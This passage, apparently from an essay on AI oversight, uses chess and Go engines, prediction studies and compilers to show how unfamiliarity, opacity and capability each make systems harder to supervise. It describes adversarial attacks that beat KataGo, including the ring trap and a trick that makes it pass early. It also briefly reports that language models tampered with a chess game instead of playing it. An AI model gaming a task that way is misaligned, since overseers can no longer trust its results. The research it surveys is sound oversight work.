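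Their proof supports something weaker. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could reduce the variation by always choosing the response whose outcome was already more common, so it would not be the best possible regulator. The best regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without making the outcomes more varied.

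The remaining rule assigns one response to each event in the system. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model. By this standard, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 19 is a model of the room, although nothing in it represents the windows or the people. Low entropy also doesn't require a good outcome, since a house that is always at 5 degrees varies as little as one that is always at 20.

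Conant and Ashby admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have also found the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" loose. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and a regulator that only copied this state to its output would count as a model.

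Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently as it receives information. But these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, and an observer could credit it with a single unchanging belief, that the door is in a position where it will stay open. A detective who rules out one suspect after another has beliefs in a much richer sense. The theorem covers both kinds of belief, so it gives no reason to think that an overseer needs a rich understanding of a system that a simple mechanism could control.

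Wentworth also works out when a regulator must contain a model. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions, receive its information in at least two batches, and be under pressure to store as little of the earlier batch as possible. The later batch must also be able to determine which of a wide range of tasks the regulator faces. Because any of these tasks could come up, the regulator must store at least the probability of every possible state of the system.

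The overseer of a general-purpose AI agent is in roughly this position, because what she learns about the agent today has to help with problems she can't foresee. Someone who supervises a chess engine knows that tomorrow's problem will be chess. Unfamiliarity should therefore be a bigger problem as a system's work becomes more varied. But Wentworth's result is about the best possible control, and an overseer who only needs to cut the power in time can manage with much less.

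### Eight combinations

If the properties are separate, we should be able to find systems with every combination of them. In this table, "capable" means better at the task than skilled people, and the overseer is someone who uses or runs the system.

| Unfamiliar? | Opaque? | Capable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Traffic lights on a fixed timer |
| No | No | Yes | A pocket calculator |
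| No | Yes | No | A four-year-old child |
| No | Yes | Yes | An optimizing compiler, which turns a programmer's code into fast machine instructions |
| Yes | No | No | A simple trading algorithm that keeps selling at prices where a person would stop |
| Yes | No | Yes | A chess endgame tablebase, which stores perfect play for positions with few pieces |
| Yes | Yes | No | A small image-recognition network that doctored pictures can fool |
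| Yes | Yes | Yes | A Go engine, or a general-purpose AI agent |

Some of these entries are debatable, because all three properties come in degrees. The tablebase was among the hardest to place. A system that people can inspect fully tends to become familiar once they have studied it, but the tablebase has stayed strange because there is so little in it to understand. Anyone can check the result listed for a position by looking up the positions that follow from it. Yet the winning moves may look aimless even to a grandmaster, and the only explanation for them is that everything else is slower or fails. The tablebase counts as transparent here because people can inspect the whole calculation, although one could argue that the lack of a satisfying explanation makes it opaque.

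The compiler is familiar because programmers have used compilers for years, not because it resembles a person. It is opaque only in practice. A programmer could trace how it produced a particular instruction, but hardly anyone does because the program is so long and has so many steps. Ashby described the same situation with a radio, whose owner can get the behaviour he wants if he knows what each position of the switch does, even if he knows nothing about the radio's contents.

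A simple trading algorithm may follow a few lines of readable rules and judge prices worse than a junior trader would. It is incapable in that sense, but it can still lose a lot of money quickly because it trades fast and has access to an account. Speed and access are part of its reach rather than its capability.

The Go engine and the AI agent are in the same row, but they pose very different control problems. The Go engine is capable in one domain and can only suggest moves, while the agent has skills in many domains and may have someone's email password.

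### Why people confuse them

In advanced AI, the three properties have a common source. Training a very large network on a lot of data makes it capable, but also opaque, because nobody wrote down how it works. The network may also reach its answers in ways no person would, which makes it unfamiliar.

The properties also affect one another. As a system becomes more capable, its plans grow longer and harder to follow, so it becomes more opaque to the same overseer. If she can't see inside it, she has to learn about it from its behaviour alone, which takes longer. By then, the developer may have replaced it with a stronger model that behaves differently.

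Goal-directedness and reach tend to rise together for commercial reasons. A company has little use for an agent that pursues goals incompetently and would not give it access to a bank account, but it may well use a competent agent and give it that access. A pocket calculator and an AI agent therefore differ in unfamiliarity, opacity, capability, goal-directedness and reach all at once, and unfamiliarity may simply be the easiest difference to notice.

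Ashby warned of a similar mistake about large systems such as economies and brains. He thought people blamed size for the difficulty of regulating them partly because size is obvious and partly because it tends to go along with the real cause, which is usually the variety of the disturbances.

Opacity and capability are hardest to separate in systems with general abilities. The calculator, the compiler and the tablebase are capable only in narrow domains. Only people and the most advanced AI systems can do a wide range of intellectual work, and both are opaque. Nobody has ever supervised a generally capable system whose workings were easy to inspect, so there is no direct evidence of how much easier such a system would be to control. Unfamiliarity is easier to isolate, because some chess and Go engines play strange moves but can do very little outside the game.

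## Unfamiliarity: chess engines, Go engines and errors people do not expect

Chess and Go engines are an imperfect test of unfamiliarity, because the strong ones are also opaque and far more skilled than people. A person may have trouble with an engine because of its skill rather than its unfamiliar style.

### How an engine picks a move

An engine searches through the positions its moves could lead to and evaluates the ones it reaches. Suppose it has two moves to choose from. One wins a pawn, worth 1 point, but lets the opponent trap a knight, worth 3, which would leave the engine's side 2 points behind. The other moves a rook backwards and leaves the engine's side at least 0.3 points ahead whatever the opponent does. The engine moves the rook. Anyone watching sees the rook retreat but not the reason for it, because the moves that would have trapped the knight are never played.

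Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, its open-source counterpart Leela and the Go program KataGo all use a neural network to guide this search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how KataGo does it. The network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. The result raises or lowers the scores of the moves that led there. Programmers call each of these passes a visit, and more visits usually make an engine play better.

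These engines learn by playing against themselves. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates of the chance of winning towards the actual results. AlphaZero's training included no human games, and nothing in it rewarded playing as people do.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack an exposed king. Most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

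The researchers suspect that people learn which ideas suit each kind of position and then rarely consider other ideas. AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. People also play against a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, whereas AlphaZero learned to seek the best move against anyone.

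The most famous strange move comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised him and the commentators with the game's 37th move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the move went against centuries of conventional wisdom and opened up new strategies for human players.

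An engine that plays strange moves can still use some familiar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts had formed inside AlphaZero's network, although nobody had put them there. The match with human concepts may get worse deeper in a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers.

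### Predicting the move and predicting the result

A beginner watching Stockfish play a grandmaster cannot predict its next move, but she can be nearly certain that the engine will win. If she could predict every move, she could play as well as Stockfish by making the moves she predicted. Some of her difficulty therefore comes from the engine's skill. She could not predict the grandmaster's moves either, even though he is human.

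Often an overseer only needs to predict the result. A chess engine's owner usually just wants it to win, so predicting a win amounts to predicting that the engine will do its job. In other jobs, side effects can matter too. A couple may be sure that their builder will finish the kitchen and still need to know whether he plans to cut through the bathroom pipes. An overseer also has to predict when a system will fail, early enough to step in. If she then takes over, she has to understand the situation it has left her in.

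In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people are worse at predicting a machine's failures than a person's when the two are equally skilled. They had 119 students play 30 rounds of a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landing attempts, some by a human and the rest by a neural network, and guessed whether each would succeed.

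The researchers had adjusted the game so that the network did no better than people, but it still flew differently. People often steadied the ship above the middle of the screen and then brought it down. The network tended to fly outside the flags and then slide the ship along the ground between them.

When the students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 66% of the human's failed landings but only 54% of the network's. Random guessing would have got 50%. For successful landings, they correctly predicted 70% of the human's and 62% of the network's. The gap between the two pilots was similar when the students did not know who was flying, so it came from the way the network flew and not from the label. The students thought they had predicted both pilots about equally well.

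This is good evidence that unfamiliarity alone can make a system harder to predict, because the two pilots were equally skilled and the students could not see inside either one. A supervisor waiting to grab the controls would have missed nearly half of the network's crashes. But the students got no feedback on their guesses, so they had little chance to learn how the network flew. A few hours of practice with feedback might have narrowed the gap.

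### Taking over halfway through

Chess commentators call a move an "engine move" if only a computer would play it. Players who copy such a move often can't follow it up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) by making strong engines share a game with weak partners.

The strong engine was a small version of Leela. The partner was usually Maia, an engine trained on millions of human games to choose the move a person of a given strength would play. Unlike Leela, Maia does not search ahead. Most of the tests used a version that imitates players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of the site's users.

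In the tag-team game, each side has a strong engine and a weak one. A coin toss before each move decides which engine plays it, and the two cannot confer. Leela, the strong engine, might therefore begin an attack that needs five exact moves in a row, and Maia, the weak one, might have to find the second.

The other game, "hand and brain", is popular with human players too. The brain names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the hand chooses which one to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain with a weaker partner, he often picks a worse move because it suits the partner better.

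Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent to do something similar:

- The tree agent searches ahead using Maia's own move probabilities and evaluations, so it expects everyone to play roughly like Maia.
- The expector simulates the next two turns for every possible result of the coin tosses, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
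- The attuned agent starts as Leela and trains further on games in which Leela and Maia play as a team.

They measured success by win-share, which counts a draw as half a win:

win-share = (wins + draws ÷ 2) ÷ games

All three agents were better teammates for Maia than Leela was. The expector did best in the tag-team game, with a win-share of about 66% against the team of Leela and Maia, and the tree agent did best in hand and brain, with 60%. But in ordinary chess against Leela alone, the agents' win-shares ranged from 0.5% to 14%, and the tree agent lost almost every game.

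In the tag-team games, the expector played slightly worse than Leela but more than made up for it through the moves that its Maia partner made. The expector's average move reduced its side's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the Maia on the other team, so the win-shares overstate how well the partners cooperated. In hand and brain, the tree agent did not help its partner find better moves on average, but its corrections of that partner led the opponents to make larger mistakes.

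Playing like Maia was not enough either. When Maia played hand and brain without a strong partner, it lost to Leela and Maia together, but it scored 40%, which is very good for an engine that plays like a weak amateur. Leela's partner could not use most of Leela's skill.

Unfamiliarity may not have been the cause, because Leela is also much stronger than Maia, and even a human grandmaster can confuse a beginner. To separate style from skill, Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong but played very differently. Agents designed for either partner lost when paired with the other, so the ability to cope with one weak partner did not carry over to another of similar strength but a different style.

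Smaller differences did less harm. The researchers also tried the expector with 23 versions of Maia, each imitating a particular person rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector predicted these partners' moves using a general model of players at that level, and its median win-share was still 53%.

All the partners were engines, so the results may not carry over to people. A person might get tired or panic, but might also learn how Leela plays. The problem is general, though. Hamade and colleagues compare the tag-team game to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand control to its driver at any moment. If the car relies on manoeuvres that only a computer could complete, the driver could crash after taking over.

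### How far people can learn a strange style

Schut and colleagues tried to teach ideas from AlphaZero to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

To find the ideas, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. At each step t of a line, the network's activity is a list of numbers z(t). The researchers looked for a list of weights v, as simple as possible, whose combined score was never lower on the preferred line:

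minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Each v is a candidate concept that might explain AlphaZero's choice.

To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and kept the concept only if this version then did better on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games described those concepts too well for them to count as new.

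Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured fairly directly how well the grandmasters could predict a strange player's moves.

All four improved their scores, from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 47%. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards.

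In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, so that several moves later White can give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the advanced pawn, the same sacrifice would lose the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles based on it and two of the next four. He described the idea in another puzzle based on the concept as useful but "not natural".

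The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is quite weak. Only four grandmasters took part, and each saw at most 16 puzzles before and 16 after. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and did not change on 3. If each of the 10 scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 would have risen about 5% of the time.

The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong, although the researchers think such experienced players already look for surprising moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

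In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change over a much longer period, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured tension, their term for how strongly unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. When tension is high, one move can change the prospects of several groups of stones.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. By this measure, professionals since 2016 play much more like the neural-network engine Leela Zero than earlier professionals did. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, around the time earlier Go programs were improving, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Playing more like an engine also does not mean being able to predict one. But the timing suggests that professionals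 gradually absorbed a style that had seemed foreign.

Even after studying AlphaZero's solutions, the four grandmasters, who were among the best players in the world, disagreed with it on more than half of the new puzzles. Their task was also made easier because the version of AlphaZero they studied never changed.

### A mistake that no amateur would make

Grandmasters and Go professionals had little reason to study how these engines lose. Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, misses some things that an amateur can see, though for years it must have seemed safe to assume that it didn't.

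Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could test how KataGo's network responded to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves in repeated games against KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo without becoming good at Go. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

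In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not seriously defend the ring until it is too late, and loses the whole ring at once.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million search visits per move. But the adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. Strong human players have also learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

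A Go engine can face unfamiliar conditions even though the rules never change, because an opponent can steer the game into positions that almost never occur in normal play, as the adversary did against KataGo. KataGo's victories over professionals gave very little evidence of how it would play in those positions.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to correct the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of them beat KataGo's strongest network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even though KataGo made 65,536 visits per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play better than any human. The new trap was a larger and longer version of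 the same ring.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence. They alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat nearly all the attacks it had faced. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, still won 81% of its games when KataGo made 512 visits per move. The defence did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched more deeply.

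The researchers also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network to test whether the usual design was at fault, but it lost to the ring strategy too. That leaves the training method as a likely cause. An engine trained only by playing against itself may rarely face such an odd strategy.

People find all versions of the ring about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. An amateur who has lost one game this way will probably watch out for any large ring in the next game.

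Unfamiliarity helps explain why KataGo's weakness surprised everyone. When a human player beats professionals, people can reasonably assume that he can also count the empty points around his own stones. Once people knew about the ring of stones, though, they could predict when KataGo would make the mistake and teach a novice to avoid it. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot explain why the weakness survived retraining, which happened because KataGo had still not learned to recognise the general shape.

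### Guessing where a machine will fail

People who use language models also have to guess where the models will fail, usually after seeing only a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a better model can lead to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not basic calculus. Its user sees it solve a hard problem and gives it all her mathematics questions. If they are split equally among the three subjects, the model gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do more than the first model.

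To find out how people make such guesses, the researchers collected 18,972 predictions. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems, on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles.

Most answers did not change how well people expected a model to do on other questions. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes fairly well. People might expect a model that got a chemistry question wrong to fail on metabolism too, but they would not draw conclusions about its arithmetic from its answer to a question about a television comedy.

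Vafa and colleagues used this small model to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared the estimates with the models' actual answers. They scored each prediction like this:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and b is how confident a person is that it will be correct. α sets how much it matters to foresee a wrong answer. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model if it was more likely than not to be right, and 99 suits someone who would insist on 99% confidence. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

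GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569). At the 99% threshold it scored lowest (0.379), and the small model Alpaca scored highest (0.392). People seem to have become too confident after seeing GPT-4 answer a question well, so they had more trouble foreseeing its remaining mistakes.

The difference at the 99% threshold is small, and the scores rest on a model of people's expectations rather than on what people did with GPT-4 over several weeks. Each prediction was also made after only a single answer. But some individual failures are striking. Llama 2, for example, correctly worked out which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical problem wrong.

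In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people make such misjudgements because they expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, which solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard than on the ones they found easy. Participants who predicted its answers expected it to fail more often on the hard problems, although this expectation was only about half as strong as it was for a human.

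In another of their experiments, participants could give each problem to a human or an AI. The AI solved 66% of the easy problems and 66% of the hard ones, whereas people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best choice was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds in which they saw the results of their choices, many participants still gave both kinds to the AI.

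They did so more often when the AI seemed humanlike. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a plain "black box", only 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these figures are rough. But the AI's success rates were the same in both groups, which suggests that a humanlike appearance encouraged people to apply the wrong intuitions.

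People make a similar mistake about what an AI will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked participants to predict the average choices that the language model GPT-4o made on behalf of a user. Their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Language models have become far more capable since most of these experiments, but their errors are still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem can make a model much less accurate. It also warns that users may trust wrong answers because the answers sound fluent and confident.

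Experience should help a supervisor learn where a particular model fails, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose a model reads 90% of invoices correctly, and all its mistakes are on handwritten ones. An accountant learns to check the handwritten invoices and stops checking the printed ones, so no errors get through. An update then raises the model's accuracy to 95%, but all the remaining mistakes are on printed invoices. The share of invoices with errors she doesn't catch rises from none to 5%, even though the model makes half as many mistakes.

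Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that updates can have this effect on people who work with a model, and that ordinary retraining tends to introduce errors in cases the old model handled correctly. To reduce these new errors, they penalised them more heavily during training. This can sacrifice some accuracy to keep the model predictable to its users, much as Hamade and colleagues' agents gave up some strength to suit their partners.

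### Stopping and limiting an engine

None of these difficulties made an engine harder to stop or restrict. Wang and colleagues restricted KataGo themselves after finding an earlier trick that made it pass its turn too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary had arranged the board so that the adversary would win if the game ended then. The trick worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead.

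The researchers added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. This stopped the trick of getting it to pass too early, and they did not need to know why its network had done so. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. The restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched ahead. But the rule did not prevent the attack that used a ring of stones, which the researchers discovered only when they attacked the restricted version.

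A rule like this helps only if someone has thought of what to forbid. An off switch doesn't require that foresight, but both are easier to rely on when a program can only place stones on a board. When researchers set language models to play against a chess engine, some tampered with the game instead of just playing it.

An overseer must still know when to use the switch. Even with a working button for taking over from the network, the students who watched the spaceship land would have failed to press it in nearly half of the landings that ended in a crash.

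## Opacity: compilers and machine-checked proofs

A compiler translates a program from a language people can write, such as C, into instructions a processor can carry out. Compilers are opaque in practice but familiar to programmers, so we can use them to study the effects of opacity largely separately from those of unfamiliarity.

### Dividing by ten without dividing

An optimizing compiler also looks for faster instructions that give the same result. Suppose a program divides a whole number n by 10 and drops the remainder. Division is slow on most processors, so GCC, a widely used free compiler, typically replaces it with a multiplication and a shift:

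n ÷ 10 → (n × 3,435,973,837), shifted right by 35 places

Shifting right by 35 places removes the last 35 binary digits. This divides the number by 2³⁵ and drops the remainder, just as removing the last two digits of 1,999 divides it by 100 and leaves 19.

The multiplier is a tenth of 2³⁵, which is 3,435,973,836.8, rounded up. Before the shift drops the fraction, the result is therefore slightly too large:

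n × 3,435,973,837 ÷ 2³⁵ = n/10 + n/(5 × 2³⁵)

If the computer stores n in 32 binary digits, n is less than 2³² and the extra term is less than 1/40. The fractional part of n/10 is at most 9/10, and 9/10 + 1/40 is less than 1, so the extra term never pushes the result up to the next whole number. The trick therefore works for all 4,294,967,296 possible values of n. For 1,999, it gives about 199.90000001, which rounds down to 199.

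Someone reading the compiler's output would find a ten-digit number that is not in the original program. Trying a few examples would not be a safe way to check it, either. A smaller version of the trick multiplies by 205 and shifts by 11 places, which divides by 2,048. It is right for every number from 0 to 1,028, so a tester who tried the first thousand numbers would find no errors. But 1,029 × 205 is 210,945, which is one more than 103 × 2,048, so the trick gives 103 instead of 102.

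### The first optimizing compiler

Programmers at first doubted that a machine could do this work well. Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that before 1954 almost all of them wrote machine instructions more or less directly and saw this as a creative art. The systems that automated some of this work made computers five or ten times slower. Enthusiasts advertised these systems as having "almost human abilities" to understand their users, but the systems did clumsy clerical work.

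Backus led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation. When he and his colleagues described their plans to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most listeners were sceptical, mainly because they did not believe the compiler's output would run fast. This doubt was fairly easy to settle, because anyone with a clock can compare the speeds of two programs without reading either.

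Small groups of one to three people each wrote one section of the compiler. When the sections began to work together in 1956, the team was "often astonished" by the results. The compiler rearranged formulas radically and added jumps that matched nothing in the original program. It might turn a statement into no instructions in one place and many scattered instructions in another. These changes made programs efficient, but Backus writes that he and his colleagues would not have thought of making them by hand.

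Each group could still explain what its own section had done. The compiler was opaque because the explanation was long and several people each knew part of it. Customers could have studied the whole compiler, since IBM sent each of them a complete listing about four or five inches thick.

Programmers didn't need to understand how the FORTRAN compiler worked in order to use it. In April 1957, a group at a Westinghouse laboratory received a deck of about 2,000 punched cards with no label or instructions. They suspected it was the compiler and got it to work by guessing. It reported a missing comma in their test program. Once they fixed that, the program printed 28 pages of correct results with a few layout errors. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so computers of the model it was written for.

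### What people relied on instead of reading

FORTRAN's users had a 51-page manual that described what each statement meant. They could run a program and check its results against known ones. When something went wrong, they telegraphed or telephoned the team, which sent correction cards to every customer.

Programmers still rely on a language standard that defines what a program should do, so they can recognise a wrong result without knowing how the compiler produced it. Compiler developers also run large collections of test programs on each new version. Errors are usually reproducible, because a compiler given the same program and settings normally produces the same instructions. A user can therefore send the developers a short program that triggers the error, and they can add it to their tests.

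Programmers can also switch the optimizer off without understanding what it does to their code. If a fault disappears when they do this for one file, they know roughly where to look, and can leave the optimizer off for that file while they wait for a fix.

### How often compilers are wrong

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested whether compilers deserve this trust. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and had several compilers translate each one. Every program printed a number summarising its calculations. If two translations of the same program printed 4 and a third printed 7, the third compiler was probably at fault.

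This method works without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. It would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Each program also had to have only one correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose effects the C standard leaves undefined.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. LLVM, another free compiler, had 202 of them, and GCC had 79, including 25 that its developers considered serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial ones did both within a few hours. One version of GCC, supplied with the Ubuntu operating system, translated a short function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255.

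Switching off the optimizer does not remove every bug. Csmith found 4 in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimization off.

But the compilers improved. On a million random programs, LLVM's rate of wrong results fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. This probably overstates the improvement for ordinary users, because the developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, and because random programs combine features of C in unusual ways. *Context and motivations*, a page about a different kind of compiler called CompCert, says that the bugs a compiler adds to everyday software are negligible compared with those already in the program.

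Csmith's results therefore support trusting a compiler for most purposes, but not for software in a pacemaker. They also show that researchers can find hundreds of errors in an opaque system by comparing outputs, without following each optimization.

### A compiler with a proof

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a C compiler for software on which lives may depend. It comes with a mathematical proof that its translations are correct. In outline, the theorem covers every source program S and compiled program C:

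If CompCert turns S into C, and S runs with behaviour B without an error, then C also runs with behaviour B.

"Behaviour" means what the outside world can observe, such as what the program reads and prints and whether it finishes. It excludes running time and memory use. The theorem also allows the compiler to refuse to translate a program, so a useless compiler that refused every program would satisfy it.

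The compiler and its proof came to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Coq checked the proof. It is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step against the rules of logic. Leroy found that on a small set of test programs, code compiled by CompCert ran about 12% slower than code compiled by GCC at GCC's second level of optimization.

Leroy did not have to prove every part of the compiler correct. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so the compiler must decide which values to keep in them. Two values that the program needs at the same time can't share a register. Finding a good arrangement is hard, but checking a proposed one is easy because it only requires going through the pairs of values that conflict.

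CompCert therefore uses an unproved program to find an arrangement and a small, proved program to check it. If the check fails, CompCert stops. Even if a neural network that nobody understood replaced the unproved program, the checker would still reject every bad arrangement. At worst, the compiler would stop too often or produce slow code.

The same approach could check a whole translation. But no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a checker that rejects every wrong translation must also reject some correct ones.

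Leroy lists what users still have to trust:

- the formal definitions of the C language and of the processor's instructions;
- the parts of the compiler that the proof did not cover, including the one that first reads the program and those that assemble the final file;
- the software that turned the proved compiler into a program people could run;
- Coq itself.

He considers Coq the least worrying of these and the definitions perhaps the most delicate. A proof can show that the compiler matches a definition of C, but people have to judge whether that definition matches the C that programmers use.

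Six of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert were in the unproved part that first reads the program. In one of them, CompCert should have compared −1 with a number that was either 0 or 1, but it treated −1 as about 4.3 billion. Another problem came from the definition of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

Yang and colleagues found optimization bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in the proved parts of this one. They spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and could not make it produce a wrong translation. Testing can't show that no bugs remain, but here the results matched what the proof implied about where to expect them.

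### Safety checks that a compiler may delete

CompCert's theorem applies only to source programs that run without an error. The C standard leaves the effect of many mistakes undefined, so a compiler may do anything with a program that makes one. This freedom lets the compiler produce faster code, because it doesn't have to allow for those mistakes.

Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, studied what happens when programmers don't realise how much freedom this gives the compiler. One of their examples is a safety check that they found in several widely used programs:

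`if (buf + len < buf) return;`

Here `buf` is the address where a block of memory begins, and `len` is the amount of data to write there. If `len` is enormous, the sum `buf + len` can pass the highest possible address and start again from zero. The sum is then smaller than `buf`, and the check stops the program from writing the data.

The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so GCC is allowed to assume it never happens. Under that assumption, `buf + len` is never smaller than `buf`, so the check does nothing and GCC deletes it to save time. An attacker can then supply the enormous length the programmer was trying to guard against.

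A similar deletion affected Linux. Some of its code used an address before checking whether the address was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. Using a null address is undefined, so GCC treated the earlier use as proof that the address was not null and removed the check. This turned a minor mistake into a weakness that attackers could use to gain extra privileges on the computer.

Wang and colleagues define the problem using an imaginary language, C*, in which these operations do what programmers tend to expect. In C*, for example, a number that gets too large always wraps round. They call code "unstable" if a compiler may change what it does under the rules of C but not under those of C*. Such code is unstable because its author in effect assumed the rules of C*.

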